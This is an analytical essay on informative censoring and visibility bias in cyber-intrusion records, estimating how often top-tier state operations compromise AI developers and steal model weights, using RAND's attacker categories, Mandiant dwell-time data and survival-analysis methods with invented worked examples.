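# Informative censoring in intrusion data: when the most capable intruders are the least likely to be detected

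## What is being estimated, and how an intrusion becomes known

Informative censoring occurs when an outcome goes unobserved for reasons related to the outcome itself. It is likely in records of computer intrusions, because an intrusion is recorded only after somebody notices it, and an attacker skilled enough to break into a well-defended company may also be skilled enough to avoid notice. If so, the records underrepresent skilled intruders, and counting their entries will underestimate how often the most capable states break into technology companies. Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, calls the general problem "visibility bias", meaning that social scientists draw inferences from reported attacks rather than studying cyberattacks directly.

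### Model weights and their theft

For companies that develop advanced AI, the intrusions that matter most are those that could lead to the theft of model weights, the numbers set during training that determine what a model can do. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. For someone who already has the weights, running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words or so. Both models are old now, but a thief still avoids the cost of training. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, its structure before training, but RAND thinks it might be possible to work this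 out from the weights.

Theft of weights is also unusually well defined, because weights are a digital artifact that somebody either has or has not copied. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques behind AI progress, which sit in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. Distillation is a different event, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers without accessing the weights. It is the subject of a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on the practices of Chinese AI companies.

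The quantity of interest is how often the most capable states get into the systems of firms like these. This rate should be higher than the rate of theft, because an intruder may fail to reach the weights or may want something else.

### Five classes of operation

A single intrusion rate would average over attackers with very different resources, from hobbyists to intelligence agencies. RAND sorts operations into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce in full. Each category describes roughly the most resources that an operation in it can draw on.

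| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
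| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. The most capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and RAND reserves OC5 for the handful of operations that those nations prioritise most. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five matching security levels, which is meant to stop OC3 operations.

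The categories classify operations rather than countries. A state that mounts an OC5 operation against one target will be running OC4 operations against many others, so identifying the country behind an intrusion does not establish the intrusion's tier. Each category also includes the capacities of those below it. A team with a billion dollars can still log in with a stolen password, and an investigator who sees only that login has little reason to suspect that the team is so well funded.

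Three groups are enough for counting: the top tier (OC5), ordinary state operations (OC4), and a criminal group (outside attackers in OC3 and below).

### From compromise to record

Suppose a state's team enters an AI developer's network through a flaw in a remote-access device, finds the model weights and copies them out. An analyst who counts such intrusions a few years later will know about this one only if several other things have happened in the meantime.

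Somebody has to discover an intrusion before it can be counted. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes espionage groups that deliberately settle on routers and remote-access devices because these typically lack the monitoring software that ordinary computers carry. Theft of model weights can also go unnoticed because copying leaves the originals in place. However, the weights of frontier models run to terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Detection rates for ordinary espionage, in which intruders may take only a few emails, might therefore understate the chance of detecting weight theft.

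The victim then has to work out what happened. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average stay of 393 days for intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor. Under a standard 90-day retention policy, logs of the entry would be deleted long before then. Some groups also clear logs and disguise their changes to files. A developer can therefore know that it had an intruder and never learn how the intruder got in or whether they took the weights.

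The next step is attribution, which often fails. Mandiant classified 41% of the clusters of attacker activity it observed in 2025 as financially motivated and 16% as espionage, leaving 43% in neither group. Even a confident label of "espionage" does not distinguish OC4 from OC5. As a result, a compromise by a top-tier attacker can be recorded without being counted as top-tier.

The last step is disclosure, for which firms have mixed incentives. A recent US Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives firms four business days to disclose an incident, counted from when they decide it is material rather than from when they find the intruder. *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* notes critics' concern that firms have reasons to delay, since disclosure can attract further attacks and alarm investors. Delay alone reduces the number of incidents recorded for the most recent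 years. The time between attack and report in the United States lengthened significantly after 2017, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*.

Security companies also publish selectively. *A tale of two cybers*, a study of their public reporting, found that they cover only a subset of threats and report publicly on only a subset of those. Their public reports favour high-end threats to high-profile victims and neglect attacks on civil society groups that cannot pay for protection. A security company that finds a sophisticated operation against a famous firm may therefore be more likely to publish it than a routine one. If so, any shortage of top-tier cases in public data must come from the earlier steps, or from secrecy by victims and governments, and these effects must be large enough to outweigh the companies' preference.

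### Who notices

An intrusion can become known in four ways. The victim's own monitoring may detect it. A security vendor or another outside party, such as a cloud provider or a customer, may notice something odd and alert the victim. An intelligence service watching the attacker may warn the victim. Or the information may leak from the attacker's side, through a defector or stolen documents.

In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, victims found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, an external entity alerted them 34% of the time, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14%. Extortion requires attackers to make themselves known, and in ransomware cases the share who did so was 44%. A state that wants to keep copying files has no such reason to reveal itself, so espionage lacks this source of discovery. The 34% includes both vendors and intelligence services, so it is impossible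 to tell how much of it came from government tips.

The 52% is a share of the intrusions that came to light and that Mandiant then investigated. Intrusions that nobody found are in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so the figure does not mean that firms catch half of their intruders.

Leaks from the attacker's side are rare but can expose a great deal at once. RAND cites a figure of 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011, which the Washington Post took from leaked government documents and published in 2013. Such leaks, and tips from an intelligence service that has penetrated the attacker's network, are valuable despite being few because they don't depend on the victim noticing anything, so they can reveal intrusions that the victim's defences missed. However, a firm cannot learn from a count of operations alone whether it was among the targets.

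### Rates, detection probabilities and an example

Two quantities describe the situation for each tier. The compromise rate, written λ, is the expected number of compromises per firm-year, where a compromise is a successful intrusion into a firm's systems, whether or not anyone ever finds out, and a firm-year is one firm observed for one year. The detection probability, written p, is the chance that a compromise becomes known by the date of analysis, meaning that somebody has discovered it and it has entered the record that the analyst is using. The rate of known compromises is their product:

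rate of known compromises = λ × p

As an invented example, suppose that 100 technology firms suffer 40 compromises by criminals, 10 by ordinary state operations and 4 by top-tier operations over ten years (1,000 firm-years). Suppose also that the chance of a compromise becoming known is 60%, 30% and 5% respectively, and that analysts assign every known case to the right tier.

| Tier | Compromises | λ | p | λ × p | Known compromises expected |
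|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 40 | 0.040 | 0.60 | 0.0240 | 24 |
| Ordinary state | 10 | 0.010 | 0.30 | 0.0030 | 3 |
| Top tier | 4 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

With an expected count of 0.2, an analyst would need five such sets of 1,000 firm-years, on average, to see one top-tier case. The analyst sees only the last column, and other values of λ and p could produce the same entry. If top-tier operations succeeded once in 5,000 firm-years and always became known, λ × p would still be 0.0002. Rarity is a plausible explanation, since RAND holds that even the most advanced states carry out OC5 operations infrequently.

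The value of p also depends on whose record it is. A p of 5% in the public record could mean that defenders discover one top-tier compromise in four and that one in five of those discoveries becomes public. A government analyst with access to every secret report would then have five times as many cases to work with. But p would also be 5% if defenders discovered one top-tier compromise in twenty and published them all, in which case the secret reports would add no cases.

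### RAND's warning

RAND's 2024 report listed the selection problem among the reasons why current assessments might understate the threat. Publicly known attacks are only a subset of those taking place, especially among the more advanced, so an analysis that relied purely on detected operations "would systematically underestimate the feasibility and frequency of advanced attack vectors". An attack vector is a method of getting at the weights, and RAND's immediate concern was which methods a defender should take seriously. The argument also applies to λ, because counting recorded operations will underestimate the rate of operations that use advanced methods if those operations are missing from the record.

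The warning is based largely on expert testimony. RAND interviewed 32 people: 6 information security specialists from national security agencies, 6 prominent figures from the security industry, 8 senior security staff and 6 other senior staff from frontier AI companies, 4 independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and 2 specialists in insider threats. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

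These experts are well placed to know, and their testimony is good evidence that the public record has little on the most capable intruders. But it is better evidence about disclosure than about discovery. The experts could only speak of attacks they had heard of, so somebody must have found those attacks, unless the experts knew of them from the attacking side. Operations that no defender ever noticed would not come up in such interviews.

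RAND adds that most advanced persistent threats, its term for state hackers and similarly patient groups, go undiscovered for years. This claim has weaker support, because RAND cites a 2017 study of how long zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor) stay secret, not how long intruders stay hidden. Mandiant's median time to discovery for espionage cases in 2025 was 122 days, but that figure covers only intruders who were eventually found, so it cannot settle the question either. RAND's experts also agreed far less about what OC4 and OC5 operations can do than about the lower categories.

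The warning tells analysts the direction of the error but not its size. In the invented example, the correction is easy because 5% of compromises are known to be detected, so dividing the 0.2 known compromises by 5% gives 4. Analysts of real intrusions don't have the equivalent number for OC5. How large is the error in the top-tier rate, and can a statistical model of the detected intrusions, or evidence from outside them, correct it?

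## Informative censoring, truncation and thinning

Whether analysts can correct the top-tier rate depends partly on why cases are missing. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they measure how long patients survive, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### Patients who leave a study

Some patients are still alive when a study ends, and others stop attending before then. Researchers know only that these patients lived at least until their last contact. Their survival times are right-censored, meaning the observer has a lower bound on the time to an event instead of the time itself.

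Researchers usually estimate survival from such data with the Kaplan–Meier method. At each time when a patient dies, they calculate the share of patients under observation who survived, and they multiply these shares together. Patients who drop out count as under observation only until they leave. The method therefore assumes independent censoring, which means that patients who drop out have the same prospects as similar patients who stay. Under this assumption, a patient's censoring time gives no information about their survival time except that it is longer (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025, *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*).

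Censoring is informative, or dependent, when it is still related to the time of the event after researchers adjust for everything they recorded. Lillelund and colleagues give the example of a cancer study that did not record tumour grade. Patients with advanced tumours relapse sooner and also drop out sooner, so the patients who remain are healthier than those who left, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is too optimistic. Observational data alone cannot show whether censoring is informative, as *Deep Copula-Based Survival Analysis for Dependent Censoring with Identifiability Guarantees* (2023) points out.

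The error can be large. Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, studied 165,464 adults on HIV treatment in Zambia, of whom 17% had been lost to follow-up. The deaths known to clinics implied a two-year mortality of 1.9%. Health workers then tried to trace a random sample of 2,892 lost patients by telephone and in person, and found out whether 2,163 of them were alive. Among the lost patients, 17% had died. Including these deaths raised two-year mortality to 7.0%, a figure that still depends on what happened to the untraced quarter of the sample. *Adjusting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up* estimated that lost patients in five other African programmes were dying at 6 to 23 times the rate of those still in care.

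### A list without the missing cases

The Zambian clinics had a name for every patient they had lost, but a list of discovered intrusions has no entries for the undiscovered ones, so nobody can sample and trace them. This is truncation, in which missed cases are absent from the data and their number is unknown. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) gives the example of an insurance deductible, where the insurer never records a loss smaller than the deductible.

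A list of intrusions contains only those discovered before it was compiled. *A framework for leveraging machine learning tools to estimate personalized survival curves* (2022) calls this right truncation. An intrusion that began a month before the list was compiled can be on it only if it was discovered within that month, so recent entries make discovery look faster than it is.

Analysts can correct for truncation if they know the rule that produced it. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) compares two sources of data on extremely old people. The International Database on Longevity collects deaths above a set age, between set dates, under documented procedures. An analyst can therefore divide the probability of each observed lifetime by the probability that a lifetime would fall inside the window. The Gerontology Research Group also validates the ages on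 its lists, but it has no specified rule for whom to include, and it is more likely to learn of record-holders. Belzile and colleagues consider those lists unsuitable for statistical analysis.

Intrusion records are more like the Gerontology Research Group's lists. Analysts can allow for the cut-off because they know the date of compilation. But nobody has documented how an attacker's skill affects the chance of being recorded.

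### Counts and firms

For an analyst who wants only a count per tier, the same loss of cases appears as thinning, in which each compromise has its own probability of being counted. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) sets out the mathematics for tuberculosis in Brazil. If the true number of cases follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) and each case has the same chance of being reported, then the numbers of reported and missed cases also follow Poisson distributions. Their means are the true mean multiplied by the chance of being reported and the chance of being missed, respectively.

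In the example of 1,000 firm-years, the top tier has a true mean of 4 compromises and a detection probability of 5%, which gives means of 0.2 known and 3.8 missed compromises. The record would contain no top-tier cases about 82% of the time. Under this model the known and missed counts are independent, so someone who knew the true rate and the detection probability would still expect 3.8 missed cases after seeing a record with no top-tier cases.

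Real intrusions are not always detected independently. A group may use one software flaw to install backdoors at dozens of firms, and the first victim to find one can tell the others what to search for. Discoveries then come in batches, so the number of known cases will vary more from decade to decade than the Poisson model predicts.

The problem changes when the analyst's data consist of firms instead of intrusions. If no firm-year in the example contains more than one compromise, about 27 of the 1,000 firm-years have a known compromise and 973 do not. About 27 of those 973 had a compromise that nobody discovered: 16 criminal, 7 ordinary state and 3.8 top-tier.

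*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for data in which some positive cases are labelled and all other cases are unlabelled. An unlabelled case may be a true negative or a hidden positive. Medical records are a typical example, because they list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, and many people with diabetes have no diagnosis.

A firm with an undiscovered intruder is a hidden positive. The compromise has already happened, so an analyst who codes the firm as "not yet compromised" has misclassified it. Watching the firm for longer with the same monitoring may never correct the entry. By contrast, a patient who survives to the end of a trial is correctly recorded as alive, because the event the researchers are waiting for has yet to happen.

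Bekker and Davis also describe a pattern in which positives that closely resemble negatives are the least likely to be labelled, as with diseases that cause few symptoms. Stealthy intruders should produce the same pattern, because they try to make a compromised network look like an uncompromised one.

### An intruder who leaves cleanly

Informative censoring in the strict sense concerns the time until an event, which here is the time from the intruder's entry until somebody discovers the intrusion. If the intruder copies the model weights, deletes the tools used and leaves, and the victim's logs expire 90 days later, the victim has nothing left to find. Observation has then ended before the event, as it does when a patient drops out of a study, although a leak from the attacker's side could still expose the theft.

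Log expiry is informative if skilled intruders are more likely to stay unnoticed until the logs are gone, or to remove their traces sooner. A 90-day retention period is not informative by itself, because it is the same for every intruder. Suppose that each month, every intrusion that can still be discovered is either detected, loses its last traces or remains discoverable, with the following invented probabilities.

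| Tier | Discovered, per month | Traces lost, per month | Ever discovered | Never discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 12% | 8% | 60% | 40% |
| Ordinary state | 6% | 14% | 30% | 70% |
| Top tier | 1% | 19% | 5% | 95% |

The share ever discovered is the first chance divided by the sum of the two, so for criminals it is 12/(12 + 8), or 60%. The monthly chances give the same detection probabilities as the original example (60%, 30% and 5%).

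Suppose an analyst has dates for all 54 compromises, including the clean departures, but doesn't know the tiers. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates that 72% would have come to light within twelve months if no traces had been lost. The correct figure is 69% overall but only 11% for the top tier. The overall error is small because most of the intruders are criminals, but for the top tier the estimate is more than six times the correct figure. Because traces do get lost, the share that actually comes to light within twelve months is 47% overall and just under 5% for the top tier.

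*A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes a partial remedy from medical statistics. Statisticians estimate each patient's chance of remaining under observation and give more weight to those who were unlikely to remain but did. In the intrusion example, each discovered top-tier compromise would count as 20. The method requires knowing these chances, and all of them must be above zero, a condition that *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) states formally. If some operations always remove their traces before anyone looks, no weighting of the discovered cases can account for them.

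Real analysts are worse off than this imaginary one, because a clean departure leaves no entry in their data. Skilled intruders also may not generally leave early. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for more than a year on average, and each extra day gave defenders another chance to notice them. A long stay could therefore raise a skilled group's overall chance of detection, even if its chance on any given day is low.

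### Not yet discovered and never to be discovered

The undiscovered intrusions at any date include some that will come to light later and some that never will. In survival analysis, Belzile and colleagues note, the share of cases that never have the event is sometimes called the cure fraction, after patients who never relapse. For intrusions, it is the never-discovered fraction. Write q for the share of compromises that somebody eventually discovers, and G(a) for the share of those discoveries made within a months of the compromise. The detection probability for compromises that are a months old is then:

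p = q × G(a)

Insurers and economists have methods of correcting for delay. Sangari and Dallal, in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, estimate how long incidents take to be reported and divide the count for each month by the share that should have been reported by now. Their correction turns an apparent recent decline in incidents into an increase. In the notation used here, it divides by G(a):

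corrected rate = (λ × p) ÷ G(a) = λ × q

The correction recovers the rate of compromises that will eventually become known, but not λ, because the delays of discovered cases contain no information about q. If g(t) is the chance that an eventual discovery takes t months, then the chance that a compromise is discovered after t months is q × g(t), and the chance that it is discovered within a months is q × G(a). An analyst who sees only discovered cases works with the ratio of the two, g(t)/G(a), in which q cancels.

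In the invented example, the three tiers have different detection probabilities, but their discovered cases have the same distribution of delays, with an average of five months. After twelve months, 93% of eventual discoveries have occurred. The top tier then has 0.186 known compromises on average, which the delay correction raises to 0.2, while the true number is 4.

Sangari and Dallal acknowledge that smaller incidents may never be reported. They check their method by predicting how many incidents will have been reported a year later. This is a sensible test of the delay correction, but it cannot reveal errors from omitting incidents that never come to light. Their fitting procedure also penalises delays of more than ten years, which makes sense for insurance but would tend to exclude espionage operations discovered very late.

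Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, assume that every case enters the database after some number of months. In the commercial database they use, the first notice of an incident came an average of 182 days after it occurred, and the database entry came another 836 days later. Much of the delay they correct for therefore arises after somebody has noticed the incident.

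They also test for selection by comparing incidents in the six months before and after US states introduced laws requiring firms to notify people of data breaches. They find no consistent change in the size of the losses or the firms, and conclude that selection bias is probably not a serious problem in their data. This is some reassurance about which breaches firms disclose, but not evidence about which breaches they discover, because a firm can only notify people of a breach it knows about.

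Epidemiologists sometimes model cases that are reported late separately from cases that are never reported. In *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data*, Stoner and Economou (2019) predict how many of Rio de Janeiro's recent dengue cases will eventually be reported, and note that even the final total may be too low because some patients never seek care. They show how to add a separate probability that a case is ever reported, but estimating it requires information other than the counts.

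### Would recording the attacker's tier be enough?

If detection depends on skill, an obvious remedy is to record skill. The statistician Donald Rubin worked out in 1976 when this works, and *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) made the definitions more precise. Data are missing completely at random if the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on any of the values. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on observed values. They are missing not at random if it depends on the missing values even after allowing for the observed ones.

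When data are missing at random, the selection is usually ignorable, meaning that an analyst can draw valid conclusions from the observed values without modelling why the others are missing. *Non-compliance and missing data in health economic evaluation* (2019) applies the same three categories to censoring, and informative censoring falls under "not at random". *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) extends the idea to hidden positives, whose chance of being labelled can depend only on their recorded attributes.

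Suppose that every known compromise is labeled with the correct tier and that all compromises within a tier are equally likely to be discovered. The known top-tier cases are then a fair sample of all top-tier cases. An analyst could use them to estimate, for example, what proportion of top-tier intruders came in through a remote-access device, without modeling detection. To estimate the total number of top-tier cases, the analyst would also need the detection probability, which the tier label does not provide.

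Intrusions within a tier are also unlikely to have equal chances of discovery. An OC5 team can use a stolen password at one firm and an unknown software flaw at another. Suppose that two of the four top-tier compromises use conspicuous methods with a 9% chance of discovery, and the other two use quiet methods with a 1% chance. The average is still 5%, but nine out of ten known cases will involve the conspicuous methods. An analyst who took the known cases as typical would misjudge how such teams work. If the analyst also measured the detection probability on conspicuous intrusions and used 9% for the whole tier, they would estimate 2.2 compromises instead of 4.

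The larger difficulty is that the attacker's tier is missing for undetected intrusions, the cases that matter most here. The tier is blank in the 973 firm-years with no known compromise, either because there was no attacker or because nobody found one. In the second case, the attacker's skill may be the reason for the blank, which would make the tier missing not at random. Attribution often fails even for discovered intrusions, and a team that hides well may also be harder to identify once found.

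Recording more about the victims would help more than recording more about the known attackers, because analysts can record an attacker's skill only after someone has found the attacker. They can record a firm's log retention period and monitoring budget whether or not anyone finds an intruder, so they can allow for both in all 1,000 firm-years.

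## Whether detection falls as attacker skill rises

The invented detection probabilities of 60%, 30% and 5% assume that better attackers are harder to catch. One reason to think so comes from an architect of Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran, who told the journalist David Sanger that the most elegant attacks, like the most elegant bank frauds, work best when the victim doesn't know about them. Farrell (2013), a political scientist, repeats the remark and adds that nobody can tell from public information how far it is true.

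The argument has three premises:

1. More skilled attackers leave fewer traces.
2. Intrusions with fewer traces take longer to discover, or never come to light.
3. The intrusions that nobody has discovered resemble those that took longest to discover.

All the direct evidence comes from intruders whom somebody eventually caught. Without the last premise, it would have no bearing on the rest.

### Hiding the evidence

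Investigators have documented how some state groups avoid leaving traces. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe a campaign against American law firms, software providers and other technology companies, which they attribute to groups with suspected links to China. In at least two cases the intruders copied virtual servers that held login data. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran. Yoder and colleagues did not see the same malware sample or control domain at two victims, so a firm could not find the intruders by searching for files and addresses that another firm had reported. In several cases the intruders had already removed their backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups.

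*ProjectSauron*, a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes an espionage toolset that infected more than 30 organisations in Russia, Iran, Rwanda and possibly elsewhere. Its operators built almost every core component separately for each target and gave each victim its own servers. They also seem to have studied four earlier toolsets and avoided the mistakes that exposed them, such as reusing domains and encryption keys. Kaspersky thinks the project required several specialist teams and probably millions of dollars. Attackers with less money have good reason to reuse their tools, even though reuse makes the attackers easier to trace from one victim to the next.

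Advanced engineering can also create traces. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a sabotage toolset from 2005 that nobody had publicly documented. The researchers had noticed that several of the most advanced toolsets, including ProjectSauron, contain the scripting language Lua, which leaves a recognisable pattern in a file. They searched old malware collections for the earliest example and found fast16. This search would have missed a cruder program without Lua.

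An ambitious operation that spends years inside dozens of organisations also gives defenders many more chances to detect it than a weekend break-in at a single office. The first premise, that detection falls as skill rises, is therefore most convincing when applied to two teams attempting the same task.

### Skill, stealth and effort

A team's skill is what it is able to do. Its stealth is how little evidence it leaves in a particular operation, and its effort is how much time and money it spends on that operation. The three are often, but not necessarily, correlated.

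The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* separates several attacker skills, using a framework by David Aitel, a former operator at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Aitel assesses how attackers obtain their tools, use them, communicate, test, keep their access and protect the secrecy of their operations. A group can do well on some of these and badly on others. The Equation group, probably a division of the NSA, hid code in the built-in software of hard drives, where it would survive a complete wipe of the disk. ProjectSauron's operators stood out for how thoroughly they isolated their operations from one another.

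Capable states also use simple methods when these are good enough. APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, targeted ambassadors, senior officers and cabinet members with emails that tricked people into giving away their passwords. *A tale of two cybers* describes this as a relatively simple deception. Such a campaign is easy to notice because some recipients will recognise the emails as fake.

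But simple methods can also be hard to detect. Kutscher reports that espionage groups often prefer stolen passwords and tools already in the victim's network to their own malware. An intruder who logs in with a valid password looks like an employee. A simple method is therefore weak evidence that an operation was easy to detect.

RAND's categories partly answer this objection, because a leading state's low-effort operation does not count as top-tier. But the word "sophisticated" in an incident report is poor evidence of the attacker's tier. When the British telecoms company TalkTalk was breached in October 2015, it described a "significant and sustained" attack, and police later arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. According to the Belfer Center paper, victims want to avoid blame and support their insurance claims, while security companies want attention for their reports. An analyst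 who took such descriptions at face value would put amateurs in the top tier and overestimate how easily top-tier attackers are caught.

A definition can also produce the opposite error. Kaspersky lists "many years" of successful theft before discovery as a distinguishing feature of a top espionage group. Anyone who classifies attackers this way will find that the best ones escape notice for years, whatever the true relationship between skill and detection.

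States want some of their operations to attract attention. Intruders who wipe a company's computers or publish its emails can expect the company to notice, however skilled they are. These operations are an exception to the claim that detection falls as attacker skill rises, but probably not an important one for model weights. A state that steals weights to use them has no reason to announce the theft, though one that wanted to embarrass the developer might publish them.

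### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant measures "dwell time", the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects the intrusion. Kutscher gives the following medians for cases Mandiant investigated in 2025.

| Type of case | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| Ransomware, attacker told the victim | 5 days |
| Ransomware, another outside party told the victim | 8 days |
| Ransomware, victim found it | 12 days |
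| All ransomware | 9 days |
| Espionage | 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days |
| All cases | 14 days |

Spies stayed more than 13 times as long as ransomware groups. Ransomware groups usually reveal themselves to collect a ransom, but this explains little of the gap, because the median stay was still only 12 days when victims found the ransomware themselves. But encrypted files are hard to miss, so even these short stays partly reflect what ransomware does rather than how skilled its users are.

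The North Korean IT workers are the best reason not to treat dwell time as a measure of skill. They use false or stolen identities to get jobs at foreign companies and earn money for the regime. Their median dwell time was 122 days, the same as the spies', but they didn't have to break in because their employers gave them access. Wanting to stay unnoticed and having a plausible reason to be in the network seem to have been enough to keep them undetected that long.

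A fairer test would compare espionage groups with one another. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed an average of 393 days, which suggests that more careful spies last longer. But that figure is a mean, which a few very long stays can raise a great deal, while the 122 days for ordinary espionage is a median. If the chance of discovery were constant, dwell times would follow an exponential distribution, and a median of 122 days would correspond to a mean of 176. Real dwell times probably vary more than this, so the mean for ordinary espionage could be higher. BRICKSTORM also attracted attention partly because its users had gone unnoticed for so long.

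Missing evidence also affects measurements of how long intrusions last, because investigators can only count from the earliest surviving sign of the intruder. According to Kutscher, detailed activity data from security software on individual computers typically lasts only 7 to 30 days, although firms often keep the alerts for 180 days or more. Some long intrusions will therefore look shorter than they were, and the error should be greatest for intruders who delete their traces.

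The overall median dwell time has fallen from 416 days in 2011 to 14 in 2025. Better detection has probably contributed, but the median would also fall if fast criminal cases became a larger share of the total. It could even fall because spies had become better at evading detection. If the intruders who used to be found after three years were now never found, their long dwell times would drop out of the data. The lower median therefore doesn't show that defenders now catch even skilled intruders quickly.

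### Oppenheimer's study of delay

Mandiant's figures cover the time until somebody detects the intruder. Oppenheimer studies a longer period, from the attack to the first media report. He started with existing datasets of cyberattacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. He added the dates of the attacks and of the first media reports, and characteristics of the attackers and their techniques. He then used survival models to estimate how the delay varied with these characteristics.

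The delay depended both on whether the attacker was a state and on what the attack did. Oppenheimer distinguishes attacks on the confidentiality of information (copying it), its integrity (altering it) and its availability (preventing people from using it). He argues that attacks missing from the data probably share the features of those that take longest to surface, and concludes that they are least likely to come from non-state actors or to target availability. The point about availability makes sense, since everyone who tries to visit a blocked website can see that something is wrong. A state's theft of model weights would target confidentiality, so it belongs to neither of the groups that are least likely to be missing.

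Oppenheimer is mainly concerned with the debate about whether states show restraint. Researchers who see few serious attacks by states may infer that states are holding back, when the attacks are in fact missing from the reports. A low count of top-tier compromises is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean that few occurred or that few were detected.

The study is good evidence that public records capture some kinds of attack more slowly than others. Truncation probably makes these differences in delay look too small, because the slower kinds have more cases still missing from the records.

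The study has two limitations as evidence about skill and discovery. First, it compares states with non-state actors, which is not the same as comparing skill levels, so it cannot show whether OC5 operations are harder to detect than OC4 ones. Second, the delay it measures includes any time between discovery and publication. A government that finds a foreign spy in its network may keep quiet for years, so state attacks could become public late even if defenders noticed them at once.

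### From late discovery to no discovery

To infer from late detection of some attacks that others are never detected, we need a further assumption about how long the evidence lasts. Suppose again that each month an intrusion has some chance of being discovered and some chance of losing its last traces. The table repeats the criminal and top-tier rows from the earlier example and adds two other invented types of intruder.

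| Type of intruder | Discovered, per month | Traces lost, per month | Average delay of discovered cases | Ever discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 12% | 8% | 5 months | 60% |
| Quiet, ordinary loss of traces | 2% | 8% | 10 months | 20% |
| Quiet, long-lasting traces | 2% | 1% | 33 months | 67% |
| Top tier | 1% | 19% | 5 months | 5% |

The average delay is one month divided by the sum of the two chances. If all intruders lose their traces at the same rate, as in the first two rows, the type that takes longer to discover also escapes more often, so Oppenheimer's inference is correct in that case.

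In the other rows, a longer delay before discovery does not go with a lower chance of detection. Intruders who are quiet but leave lasting traces take 33 months to discover on average, yet defenders eventually find a larger share of them than of the criminals. The top-tier intruders almost always escape, but defenders find the few they catch as quickly as they find criminals. An analyst who looked only at delays would expect the quiet intruders who leave traces to account for most of the missing cases, but only a third of their intrusions are missing, compared with most top-tier intrusions.

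A long delay does at least show that the monthly chance of discovery is low. If the monthly chances of discovery and of losing the last traces are constant, an average delay of 393 days (about 13 months) means that they add up to about 8%, so the chance of discovery is at most about 8%. The delay does not show how many similar intruders' last traces disappeared before anyone found them. The backdoors that investigators found only in backups show that this can happen, because a firm without those backups might have found nothing.

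The inference is more reliable for long-term espionage than for a quick theft. A spy who wants next year's emails has to maintain some means of access, which defenders could find, whereas a team that wants one set of model weights can leave once it has them. The Belfer Center paper treats speed as a likely sign of skill, so a top-tier team's intrusion could realistically be short and leave little evidence, although the size of the weights may slow the copying.

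Skill can reduce detection by making an intruder harder to notice and by removing the evidence sooner. Both lower the share of intrusions ever discovered, but among those that are discovered, the first lengthens the delay before discovery and the second shortens it. Skilled attackers could therefore escape more often even if their known intrusions did not come to light unusually late.

### Toolsets found after many years

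A few state toolsets remained unknown for far longer than is typical in espionage cases. Kaspersky traces ProjectSauron to at least June 2011, more than four years before one of its products for catching targeted attacks detected unusual traffic in a customer's network in September 2015. The company then found the other victims, but it never learned how the attackers first got in. It calls the known victims the tip of the iceberg, which is plausible but only a guess, because Kaspersky can see only computers that run its products.

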